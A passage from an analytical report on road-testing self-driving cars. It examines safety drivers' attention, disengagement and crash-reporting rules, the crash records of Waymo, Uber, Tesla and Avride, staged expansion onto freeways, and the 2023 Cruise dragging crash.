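The second Volvo experiment suggests that an occasional fault is not enough to keep drivers attentive. The car drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. The drift should have taught everyone that the car could fail, but five still hit the bag, about the same proportion as in the third experiment. Participants may have regained their trust in the car within 15 minutes, or they may have concluded only that it was bad at keeping its lane. A training programme would therefore need many faults of different kinds, and drivers who expect faults on the track may still relax on the street. Deliberately causing faults in public traffic would solve that problem, but it is hard to defend unless the faults are harmless, such as missed turns, because it creates danger.

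SAE International's J3018 gives guidance on road tests of prototype vehicles at Levels 3 to 5, including how to train the people who supervise them. Regulators can ask companies whether they follow it, and its existence makes it harder for a company to claim that it did not know what good practice was. But following the guidance does not show that a particular company's drivers catch enough failures. Koopman and Osyk argue that a credible safety case must also show that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and can manage the failures that occur, and that the automated driving system fails in ways a human can supervise.

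### Whether poor supervision is better than none

Waymo concluded early on that the safest car would be one that needs no human intervention, Axios reports. MITRE similarly argues that systems that fall back on a human might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, and doubts that developers can reach full automation through stages that still rely on a human.

This argument is good for deciding what to sell but much weaker for deciding how to test, because the car has to become safe before anyone can sensibly leave it unsupervised. Even the Volvo participants, with no professional training and only seconds to respond, avoided the object 72 percent of the time. For a given ADS, a supervisor who misses a quarter of the dangerous failures still prevents the other three quarters, provided that the supervisor does not cause many crashes by intervening wrongly. The main danger of poor supervision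 is that a developer mistakes it for good supervision and puts a car on public roads, or on faster ones, sooner than it otherwise would.

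## What the records of supervised test fleets show

American companies have had to report both takeovers and crashes. California collected reports of takeovers, known as disengagements, from companies that tested there. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, collects crash reports nationwide. If a safety driver misses a failure and no harm follows, usually nobody records it.

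### Who reports what

Under California's old rules, companies with test permits filed a disengagement report every year. The state counted only certain safety-relevant takeovers, as Schwall and colleagues note, so a company's own logs could contain far more. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars running under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*. A company that moved its cars from testing to commercial service therefore reported less about them, even on the same streets.

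California's 2026 rules replace the earlier reports with system-failure reports. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a revised draft in which companies testing driverless cars would file these monthly and companies with deployment permits would file them quarterly. Inside Global Tech reports that since July 2026, police officers have been able to send a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law, and that the company has 72 hours to respond.

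The new reports may also have a gap, because companies that read "malfunction" narrowly will leave out design errors. California's reports use SAE International's term for a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. In Tempe, Uber's automated driving system misjudged a pedestrian for several seconds, but it reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, according to the NTSB. The software was working as its engineers had designed it.

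NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a list of named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. It covers prototypes, with or without a safety driver. A crash counts if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if a driver took over just before impact. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing. They have until the middle of the following month to report a less serious crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the test car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved.

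The $1,000 threshold leaves out many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary test car. NHTSA doesn't collect near misses or mileage either, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage from another source. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects and says that it is not designed for comparing companies.

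Companies must report an alleged crash even if they have not verified it. NHTSA does not require an independent check of these reports, but it does compare them with police reports, news coverage and complaints. A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that an outsider would want when judging the ADS: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the narrative of what happened.

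### Why fewer disengagements may not mean a safer car

Let f again be the number of dangerous ADS failures per mile, and m the share of them that the safety driver misses. Suppose the driver also takes over c times per mile when the ADS would have coped. Leaving aside the times when the system itself hands over control, the disengagement rate is

D = f × (1 − m) + c

Only f describes the car. D falls when the software improves, but also when the driver becomes less cautious or misses more failures. If the driver never intervened, the test would record no disengagements, however often the software failed.

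In an invented example, a car fails dangerously 100 times every million miles. An alert driver corrects 98 of these failures and takes over another 900 times out of caution, for a total of 998 disengagements. After some months, the driver trusts the car more, and over the same distance corrects only 90 failures and takes over 400 times out of caution. Disengagements fall by about half, to 490, although the software is the same and uncorrected failures have risen from two to ten.

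Companies also choose where they test. If a car needs one takeover per 1,000 miles in the city and one per 20,000 on motorways, a company that divides its driving equally between them will report about one per 1,900 miles. If it moves to 90 percent motorway driving, it can report about one per 6,900 miles with the same software.

For these reasons, a falling trend is weak evidence even when companies report the numbers honestly. Zhao and colleagues think that extrapolating the trend can help a company plan its testing but cannot support a claim about safety.

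Uber tried to separate serious takeovers from trivial ones. After each takeover, the car's tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for a takeover without a hazard, usually because the car had behaved oddly. The operator had to choose between them without knowing what the car would have done next.

### Replaying what the operators prevented

To address that question, Schwall and colleagues applied Waymo's simulations to 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove near Phoenix in 2019 with operators at the wheel. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

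Waymo did not automatically count an overlap between the car's simulated path and another road user's recorded movements as a collision, because the other road user might have reacted in time. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind hits it, but a real driver would probably have braked and avoided the crash. In such cases Waymo replaced the recording with its model of human reactions and counted only the contacts that remained.

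The results, together with the contacts that really happened, came to 47 events.

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (one vehicle crosses or turns into the other's path) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

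The paper lists two real contacts among the simulated events, using the worse outcome they would have had without the operator. One of the rear-end crashes happened in driverless operation. The supervised miles therefore included 19 real contacts, and would have included 46 without the operators.

In most of the actual collisions, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, which operators can do little to prevent. Operators prevented or softened almost all the angled crashes. In national figures for urban roads with limits up to 45 mph, angled crashes account for 24 percent of fatal crashes and rear-end crashes for only 5 percent. A supervised fleet's crash record can therefore leave out many of the most dangerous crashes the car would have without an operator, including those that other drivers start.

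According to the paper, more than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The other 27 prevented a contact, so the fleet must have had more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. Nearly all were routine or cautious, so a change in the operators' habits could have affected the total far more than a change in the danger.

The replay depends on Waymo's assumptions about other people. Its model gives one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. In the simulated head-on crash, a vehicle was driving the wrong way at night. Waymo assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react, and the vehicle hit the stopped Waymo car at 29 mph. That assumption was cautious, but outsiders can't check the others because the models are proprietary. Replay also misses any failure the operator did not notice.

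Waymo did not expect life-threatening injuries from any of the 47 events, but 6.1 million miles is far too few to learn much about the risk of death.

### Uber's record before Tempe

Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. According to the NTSB, another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. In two more, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. The test car hit something in only two cases. In one, it hit a bent bollard that leaned out of a bicycle lane into its path. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

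Judged by who hit whom, Uber's record is mild and closely resembles the real contacts in Waymo's data. No Uber car had hit a pedestrian, but that is weak reassurance, because only about 2 percent of human drivers' crashes involve striking a pedestrian or cyclist. A list of 37 crashes in the same proportions would include no such crash almost half the time.

The list also leaves out crashes that the operators prevented. When the software misjudged a jaywalker, the mistake did not appear in the crash record as long as the operator was watching and braked in time.

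With hindsight, the collision with the bollard deserved more attention than the 33 collisions in which others hit the test car. The bollard was partly in the lane, the software drove the car into it, and the operator did not prevent the impact. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg involved the same two failures. The damaged bollard was a reason to ask why neither the car nor the operator had reacted, though it would hardly have justified stopping the programme.

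Regulators can now look for such patterns across a company's reports. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a developer testing in Dallas and Austin, after finding 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes or merge without yielding.

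The order worked as intended here. NHTSA could see without a crash rate that the cars were repeating the same mistakes and that the monitors were not reliably correcting them. Avride replied that its incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage, which may be true but would not make the lane changes safe.

### Tesla's first months in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It started with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board, and reported 14 crashes in roughly eight months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). A monitor was probably on board in all 14 crashes, since the first reported crashes without one happened in May 2026.

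These crashes led to a widely repeated claim that Tesla's cars crash four to eight times as often as human drivers. Gioino (2026) sets out the calculation in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*. Tesla's cars had driven about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Dividing 800,000 miles by 14 crashes gives one crash per 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's own safety report, the average driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would mean 3.5 crashes in 800,000 miles. Gioino also cites a figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which he attributes to NHTSA and which would mean 1.6 crashes. Tesla's 14 crashes are 4 times the first number and almost 9 times the second.

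Chance alone does not explain the gap. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 14 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.7 to 23.5 for the true average. Even the lower figure is about twice the number expected from Tesla's benchmark.

The choice of benchmark matters more. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes, but their estimate including unreported crashes is one per 262,000 miles. Companies have to report much more minor incidents to NHTSA than most drivers report to anyone. Of the five crashes Tesla had most recently reported when Gioino wrote, two were cars backing into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph, one was a contact with a truck at 4 mph, and one was a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Only the fifth, in which a car drove into a fixed object at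 17 mph, sounds like one a human driver would probably have had to report.

The table shows how much the result depends on these choices. The rows with seven crashes leave out half of the 14, on the assumption that those were too slight to appear in crash statistics for human drivers.

| Crashes counted | Human benchmark (miles per crash) | Expected in 800,000 miles | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
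|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 500,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 to 14.7 |
| 14 | 262,000, with unreported crashes | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 to 7.7 |
| 14 | 229,000, from Tesla | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 6.7 |
| 7 | 262,000, with unreported crashes | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 4.7 |
| 7 | 229,000, from Tesla | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 4.1 |

With seven crashes, the evidence no longer rules out a crash rate as low as that of human drivers, but the best estimate is still about twice as high.

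The mileage figure of 800,000 is also uncertain because it is extrapolated from paid miles, which presumably exclude driving without a passenger. If empty driving added another 50%, the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.7. National benchmarks also include long stretches of motorway, which have fewer poles and parked cars to hit than Austin's streets.

The low speeds of Tesla's crashes are a good reason to doubt the eightfold claim. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, counts 17 incidents in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 mph. Like some other defenders of Tesla, Alvarez also says that other people caused many of the crashes, such as when a bus clipped a mirror and a motor scooter hit a parked car. This is a weaker reason to doubt the claim, because human drivers' crash statistics also include collisions that others caused.

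For months nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check who was at fault, because Tesla had redacted the narrative of every crash. Gioino reports that no other company did this. Tesla first reported a July 2025 collision with an SUV at 2 mph as property damage only, but later changed the report to say that someone had gone to hospital. In a letter opening an audit of the company's reporting, NHTSA wrote that Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A count made early in 2026 could therefore have been too low.

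The claim that Tesla's supervised cars crashed eight times as often as human drivers is therefore not justified. It is plausible that they crashed somewhat more often, which would be worrying in a service with an employee in every car, but 14 mostly slow crashes and an estimated mileage aren't enough to establish that.

### The count since then

NHTSA publishes the reports as downloadable data files. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article highly critical of Tesla, counts 43 crashes of the company's self-driving taxis in the files up to September 2026. Nineteen happened with a safety monitor on board and 24 without one, after Tesla began removing the monitors in January. Two of the 19 caused injuries, and one of those sent someone to hospital.

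More of the narratives are now readable, and they show that the category covers different kinds of events. In five of the 43 crashes, an employee was driving the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five. Another report, from September 2026, describes a car driving over a pothole at 29 mph, after which a passenger claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* shows that this was recorded as a crash with a fixed object and a hospital visit, although a taxi driver's crash record would probably not include a pothole.

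Companies have also sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as ADS crashes, and vice versa, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The rule on minor damage applies only to an ADS, so a company that files its cars as driver assistance will have fewer crashes to report, even if the cars perform the same.

### The risk of the trial and the safety of the car

What matters to a cyclist in Austin is how often the test cars hit something, regardless of whether the software, the monitor or a remote employee failed. A supervised crash record measures this. It combines the rate of uncorrected failures, R, with the rate of crashes that other people cause. The presence of a monitor is therefore not a flaw in the data for judging the trial.

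A supervised fleet's crash record reflects both the car and its monitor, so it can't be used to judge the car alone. Tesla's 14 crashes are the ones its monitors didn't prevent. The software alone would probably have had more, but the crash reports don't show how many. Waymo's figures, 46 contacts without operators and 19 with them, can't be used to estimate Tesla's number, because the two companies' monitors may have different controls and habits. A company would have to replay its own takeovers in simulation and publish the results, and the public would still have to rely on the company's models.

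Comparing a fleet's supervised crashes with its driverless ones does not solve this either, because companies tend to put a person in the car when they expect the driving to be harder. Tesla's Cybercab, designed as a driverless taxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, adds that four happened on driverless taxi duty at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened in higher-speed trials with a test driver on board. The speed is a likelier explanation for the injuries than the test driver's presence. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need the miles driven at each speed, with and without a person on board, and NHTSA's order does not require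 companies to report them.

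## Widening where the cars drive and taking the safety driver out

Developers usually begin where speeds are low and few kinds of situation arise, collect evidence, and then relax one limit of the ODD at a time to allow a larger area, faster roads, night driving, rain or freeways. Requiring a safety driver is another of these limits, and companies tend to relax it in a small area first, often with their own employees as the only passengers. Waymo's expansion includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

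Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, followed the same pattern in San Francisco. In June 2022 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides, but only on certain streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. Fourteen months later the state let it charge for rides across the city at any hour.

### The case for small steps

The argument for this method is that it exposes more people to risk only as evidence of the cars' safety grows. If a serious fault appears while 20 cars are driving on slow streets, it will endanger few people, and any collisions will be less severe than on a freeway. Changing one limit at a time also makes a new failure easier to trace.

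Expanding testing in proportion to the miles already driven limits harm less than it seems to. Driving N miles without a failure only rules out failure rates above about 3/N per mile, so if the next stage adds another N miles, a car at that limit would average three failures during that stage. If that stage is also free of failures, doubling the total again carries the same possible average of three. To keep that average down to 0.03, each stage could add only 1% of the miles already driven, and getting from 1 million miles to 100 million would take more than 460 stages.

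Small steps do limit the number of failures after the first. If the developer stops at the first death, a dangerous car kills one person on average before it comes off the road, whatever its death rate. Without that rule, a large fleet of them could kill many more. The benefit depends on stopping quickly, though, and a whole fleet running the same software can make the same mistake on the same night.

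A developer can promise more if it had good reasons, before the first driverless mile, to think the car safe. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao and colleagues used, can show how much more. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the car will never be to blame for a death, and allows that otherwise its death rate F could be anything. After n miles without a death, the chance of another n without one is

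[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−2Fn)] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−Fn)]

with F set to whatever value makes the result smallest. For an assessor who began at 90 percent confidence, the chance is at least 97 percent. At 50 percent it is at least 83 percent, and at 10 percent only 48. These guarantees do not depend on n, so they are as good at the first doubling as at the eighth. But they are only as good as θ, which has to come from evidence other than the miles.

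### What miles inside the old limits leave out

All of this assumes that the car keeps driving in the same conditions, which is exactly what an expansion changes. A car's failure rate per mile is a sum over the situations it meets:

failure rate = Σ p × f

where p is how often a situation arises per mile and f is the chance that the car mishandles it. Inside the old limits, p is zero for some situations, so driving there gives no information about f. A car that stays off freeways never meets a lane closed with cones at 65 mph, however many million miles it covers. Staged expansion needs performance in the old conditions to predict performance in the new ones, and this is its weakest premise.

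Some effects of moving onto freeways are easy to foresee. Going from 45 to 65 mph roughly doubles the braking distance and the energy of an impact, so the car has to recognise an obstacle from much farther away. On a quiet street, a car that can't proceed can usually stop and wait for help, but stopping in a freeway lane creates a new hazard. The limits on where and when a car may drive also interact. Six limits that can each be on or off make 64 combinations, and a car that handles rain in the city and dry freeways may still fail on a wet freeway at night.

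Unlike the other steps, taking the safety driver out removes a protection without changing the roads. If the driver had been missing 1 dangerous failure in 50, the rate of uncorrected failures rises fiftyfold when the driver leaves, even though the software and streets are the same. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but they will rarely be quick enough to prevent a collision.

### Koopman's objection

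Koopman objects to using each period of operation to justify the next, which he calls bootstrapping. If a company needs driverless miles to show that its car is safe without a driver, it does not yet know that the car is safe, and those miles test the car on the public without the main safeguard. Dividing the test into phases does not solve this, because each phase begins before there is any evidence from that phase.

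Koopman (2023) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, slides dated October 24, 2023 and published by San Francisco's county transportation authority, that proving safety will take more than 100 million miles. At the time, each company had driven about 5 million in San Francisco. He compares declaring victory at that point to collecting a medal after the first mile or so of a marathon. The comparison is fair for deaths, because even a car ten times as deadly as human drivers would more likely than not cover 5 million miles without killing anyone.

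He also rejects the claim that a future reduction in risk justifies taking chances now. He thinks policy should aim to "do no harm" and cities should expect no deaths from these cars for several years.

Developers reply that they take the safety driver out only after simulation, track tests and supervised driving have convinced them the car is safe, and that the driverless miles confirm that judgement rather than form it. They can add that supervised driving will never settle whether the car is safe, because when the safety driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done. They can also argue that people go on dying in ordinary crashes while developers wait.

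Developers' own descriptions give some support to Koopman's objection, although nobody can demand 100 million driverless miles before the first one. When Waymo recalled its software in November 2026, a spokesperson called the recalls standard steps in "validating and refining our technology as we scale to more complex driving environments" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). If scaling up is part of how the company validates the technology, then people on the newly added roads are taking part in the validation. The objection is strong against a developer that relies mostly on its clean record elsewhere, but much weaker if the developer can show how it knows the car will cope with each situation a new stage adds.

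### Waymo's road to the freeway

Waymo gradually removed safety drivers and expanded where its cars drive. Google began the project in 2009, and ten years later most of its cars near Phoenix still had an operator at the wheel. The company opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. In January 2024 it began sending driverless cars onto Phoenix freeways with employees as passengers. Public freeway rides started in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Fox News reports, and later reached Miami and Austin.

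The company had run a public driverless service for five years, and had carried its own staff on driverless freeway trips for almost two, before it began selling freeway rides. Within six months of that launch, its cars were driving into construction zones.

| 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway work zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them |
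| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall the software |
| June 16 to 29 | | All driverless cars received new software; freeway driving resumed from June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes | Waymo updated the software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |

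The account of events up to June comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in. The account of the autumn comes from Wilkins and from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The form shows that Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, before the two pauses that news reports usually count for 2026, in May and November.

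Each repair seems to have dealt better with the previous failure than with the next one. In April, the cars missed signs at closed ramps. In May, they entered work zones from the neighbouring lane, in some cases because the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the work zone. The June software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help, but by October cars were in closed lanes again.

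The June repair did not eliminate these events. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it made them rarer, because that would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove or, better still, how many closures they passed.

None of the autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in Waymo's crash statistics, which are much better than those of human drivers. Those statistics could therefore have kept supporting the expansion even while cars continued to drive at speed toward places where people work on foot.

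Waymo had also been testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. One plausible explanation for why the fault didn't show up in those tests is that they covered too few miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car wrongly enters a closed lane once every 500,000 freeway miles on average. There is an 82 percent chance that this never happens in 100,000 miles of supervised freeway driving, but it would happen about twice a week in a public service that drives a million freeway miles a week. A specialist who notices cones ahead may also take over before it is clear what the car was going to do.

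### The November suspension and recalls

Two events in the Bay Area led to California's order. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, highway patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using police cars to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

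The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and saying the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrections. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

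The order moved Waymo back one stage, but only on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that city rides continued, as did freeway testing with specialists at the wheel. Before it reopens the freeways to driverless cars, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This is a better test than a number of miles because it covers the situations in which the cars failed.

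On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no remedy yet, so the company is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

The other recall concerns junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that repair on November 6. Officers direct traffic in every city, so this fault could arise without freeway driving. Even within the same operating limits, a growing fleet meets rarer situations because it drives more.

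Waymo's other recent recalls show how differently a company can react to such discoveries. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo did not need to understand the fault fully to reduce the danger. While it worked on a repair, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could drive and updated their maps, as a letter from NHTSA notes.

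Waymo relied on a software repair to fix how its cars responded to school buses. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, after numerous incidents of cars passing stopped buses, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of these incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was in place.

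### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. Its driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked too late and hit her at about 19 mph.

The Cruise car stopped with the woman underneath it. Its ADS misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over and clear the lane. So it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until a problem with the speed of one wheel made it stop again. She survived with serious injuries.

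Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that one of the car's side cameras showed the woman's legs while she was under the car, but the ADS did not keep track of them. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

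On the morning after the crash, Cruise met the California DMV and other authorities. Its staff planned to play the whole video without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The DMV maintained that it had seen nothing beyond the first stop, and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA and its statements to journalists, though it told journalists a good deal about the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive the regulators, but it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

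On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Two days later the company stopped driverless operation everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

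### Why no earlier stage had caught it

Supervised testing could hardly have revealed what the car did after hitting someone, because a safety driver who feels an impact brakes and takes over before the ADS carries out its next maneuver. Cruise could have driven with safety drivers for many more years without seeing the car try to pull over with a person beneath it.

Simulation often has the same gap. Many simulated tests are designed to count collisions, so they end at the moment of collision and don't measure what the software would do afterwards.

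Driving more miles without a safety driver was not a practical way to find the fault either. Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have a 61 to 95 percent chance of driving its first 5 million miles without one. Pulling over was usually right after minor collisions, which are much more common, and city officials had complained about Cruise cars that stopped and blocked the street. Each time a car pulled over after a harmless collision, it would have looked like evidence that the rule worked.

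Expanding in smaller steps would not have helped. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the company agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet. That halved the exposure to any software fault, but the remaining cars were still programmed to respond to a crash in the same way.

Engineers could have anticipated this fault. People do end up under cars, so whether someone is underneath is an obvious question to ask about a car programmed to move after a collision. Engineers could then have tested what the car would do on a closed track with a dummy. Koopman's objection is especially strong here because Cruise could have looked for the danger without putting anyone at risk, instead of discovering it on a public road.

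### Tesla takes out its monitors

In January 2026, seven months after its Austin service opened, Tesla began taking the safety monitors out of its cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said the company was mixing a few unsupervised cars into a fleet that still had monitors, and that the unsupervised share would increase.

This is staged expansion in form, and starting with a few cars was sensible. But the public evidence for the step was thin. It was mainly a total mileage, crash reports whose narratives Tesla had redacted, and safety figures for its driver-assistance product, which has an owner at the wheel.

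By then the fleet had driven roughly 800,000 miles and had 14 crashes, most of them at low speed. Human drivers would have about 0.6 reported injuries over that distance. Even if the fleet had caused no injuries, its record would only have ruled out an injury rate more than about five times the human rate, and only for cars supervised by a safety driver.

Tesla may well have had better evidence. It may have replayed its monitors' takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did with its Phoenix data, and found nothing serious. Publishing such results would have answered much of the criticism. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was careful or merely hopeful. Even so, the company was planning to move into seven new areas during 2026, according to *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026).

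On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over the driving. Tesla told the government it would add cars and places gradually, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). At first the driverless Cybercabs stopped running at 11 p.m. each night, Loynds reports, but by mid-November Tesla was offering rides around the clock in all its cities.

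Night driving is a real change for a car that relies on cameras and has no lidar. In two months, a small fleet can gain some experience of driving after dark, but far too little to show from crash counts that it is as safe at night as in daylight. In Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, Tesla tested Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, under human supervision. That is the usual first stage in a new city, and it is much easier to defend.

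### When to move forward and when to move back

A sound rule would require the developer to list the new situations each step adds before taking it, and then to count encounters with those situations instead of miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car wrongly enters a closed lane less than once in 1,000 closures, the developer would need about 3,000 closures without a failure. Ten supervised cars that each pass ten closures a night would reach that number in a month, and most of those passes could be planned. Each time the safety driver takes over, engineers would have to work out whether the car would have stayed out of the lane by itself.

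Some behaviour will never appear in trials with a safety driver, because the driver always prevents it. The rule should therefore require tests, on a track and in simulation, of what the car does after a collision, after losing a sensor, or when it has stopped somewhere dangerous. These tests should continue past the crash. Before removing the driver, the developer should also have to show what its drivers have been preventing, including how many dangerous failures they corrected, because otherwise it can't know what will happen without them.

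The number of cars at a new stage needs a cap, at least for the first weeks. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes in one day because they had the same fault. If ten cars had been allowed on Bay Area freeways instead of the whole local fleet, the company would probably have learned about the fault from one or two of them. The cap should return after a major change to the software.

The conditions for moving back are also best settled in advance, while nobody is under pressure to keep a service running, and they should include events in which no one was harmed. Waymo deserves some credit because its safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents and the company, as it told Quartz (2026), notified state and federal regulators. But the June form describes no period of supervised driving with the new software before the cars returned to freeways, nine days after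 the update began. Waymo does seem to have phased the return, since on July 29 *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as just beginning.

When a fault comes back after the developer thought it had repaired it, the developer has misunderstood either the fault or the repair. It should then have to test many variations of the failure, with different signs, cones, lanes and light, and return to the road with specialists at the wheel before it sends out empty cars. By this standard, Waymo should have taken its cars off the freeways in October, as soon as closed-lane incidents began to recur, rather than in mid-November.

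None of this works if the regulator learns only what the company chooses to tell it. After a serious crash, Cruise's regulators needed the complete video and the car's logs, and getting them should not have depended on an internet connection or on someone's willingness to describe the worst part. A rule for moving back to an earlier stage of testing should require the company to hand over the video and logs automatically.

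A strict rule would pause some cars that later turn out to be safe, and if those cars are safer than human drivers, pausing them would also lead to deaths. A pause does less harm when it covers only part of a service. Waymo's freeway trips stopped in November, but it kept giving hundreds of thousands of city rides each week.

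## How driverless cars' crash rates compare with those of human drivers

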